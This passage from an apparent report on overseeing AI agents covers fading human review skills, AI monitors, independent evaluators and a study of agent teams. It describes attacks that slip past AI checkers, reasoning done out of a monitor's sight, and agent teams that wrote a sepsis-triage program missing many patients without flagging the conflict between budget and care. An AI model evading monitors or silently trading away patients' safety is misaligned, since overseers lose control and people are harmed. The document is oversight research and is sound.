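Grouping actions looks the most promising, because people reject plans much more often than single commands. Adding delays or questions to every request could backfire, because users can switch the requests off. It would make more sense to save the delays and questions for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

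### Losing the skill to check

A company may let its reviewers' skills fade even if it foresees the loss and pays for every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how with a model based on d′, the measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work. They add up the squared d′ from each source of evidence:

d′² = baseline + human skill + automatic checker

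The baseline, 0.25 in the example, is people's detection skill without special training. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, their catch rate is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d′ − 1.645, where d′ is their detection skill. The table uses this formula to show how much an extra unit of skill raises the catch rate.

| Automatic checker (d′²) | Catch rate with skill 1 | Catch rate with skill 2 |
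|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 30% | 44% |
| Weak (2.25) | 59% | 68% |
| Strong (16) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

An extra unit of skill catches another 9% of the errors when the checker is weak, but only about 0.2% more when it is strong. A company with a strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for the practice that maintains the skill, even though the skill would be most valuable when the checker fails.

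Gan and Gan simulated companies that weigh these costs over time. The company with the strongest checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but it gave its staff no routine practice and caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. The company with the weakest checker caught 86.8% normally and 75.0% after a failure. Over the long run, the company with the strongest checker still missed fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. These figures depend on the assumed costs and rates of forgetting.

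Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they must start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1/0.9³) to have enough left in the fourth period.

The closest real evidence comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan note that the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that skills declined. A study of 126 airline pilots found that recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Neither study tested whether a better checker leads an organisation to cut back on practice.

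If its checker breaks down, a software company can stop making changes until the checker works again. Gan and Gan accept that a company that can safely wait needs few skilled staff in reserve, or none. Waiting works for most ordinary outages, but not when a repair is urgent or when the checker gets worse without anyone noticing. A company can detect this decline by regularly testing the checker on known errors.

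To maintain its reviewers' skills, a software company could borrow from the rules for American nuclear reactor operators. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. The company could require reviewers to do a minimum amount of reviewing without AI and then take a test.

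### AI models as checkers

AI caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and Anthropic found that the AI's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But it still missed some attacks designed to get past it. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

The main worry is that a model may overlook the mistakes a similar model makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the agent's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose an agent puts a flaw in 10% of its changes and the checker misses 20% of flaws that people planted. If the two fail independently, 2% of changes will contain an uncaught flaw. If the checker instead misses half of the agent's own flaws, the figure is 5% and the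 ratio is 2.5.

Using a model from another company may not solve this. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies. People can also miss the same things a machine misses, as Anthropic's testers did. Fixed rules are more independent. In Tan's example of designing an aircraft wing part, a program written by AI had to pass 23 automatic checks before engineers used its output. Such checks give the same answer every time, but they find only faults that someone thought to write a rule for.

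A monitor can also read the agent's written reasoning, which may reveal a bad plan before the agent acts on it. This check is becoming less reliable because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it out, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

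Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine activity inside the model. Some of its tools translate that activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. For now, they are best used to flag cases for closer inspection, alongside limits on what an agent can access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

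Someone also has to check whether a company's monitors and reviewers are effective. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

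Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic had the right to remove information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on the removed evidence.

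Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, but that is still better than having to trust Anthropic. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Closer access may simply expose evaluators to more secrets.

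Six people can't approve the actions of a company's agents one by one, but they could re-examine a random sample of approved actions and publish the catch rate and the false override rate. Publishing these rates would probably reveal no trade secrets.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split a task among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams act as safely as one agent working alone. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

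The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it stayed within budget, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

A single agent favoured the patients more than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability did not always widen the gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one, at 3 points, when the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

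Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A manager agent had divided the sepsis program among eight coding agents. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or to fix harmful results when they found them. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

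The researchers also tried making one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Separately, they had the manager write a safety requirements document. The table gives the average increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that increase the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

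| Arrangement | Increase | Explained by testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The document seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Combining the lead and the document was also most reliable for the recommender, but the agents' testing and fixing of that program clearly explained the gap for only one model. All the models were from the Claude family, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested and fixed the program.

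A safer result here means one that puts patients ahead of the budget. Most people would want that, but the teams that spent less were also following an instruction. It would have been better for the agents to report that the two goals conflicted and let a person choose. The lead in these experiments was an AI agent, so naming a lead doesn't put a human in charge. But a human approver can ask the lead for the results of a test on the whole program, and check them without reading all eight parts of the code.
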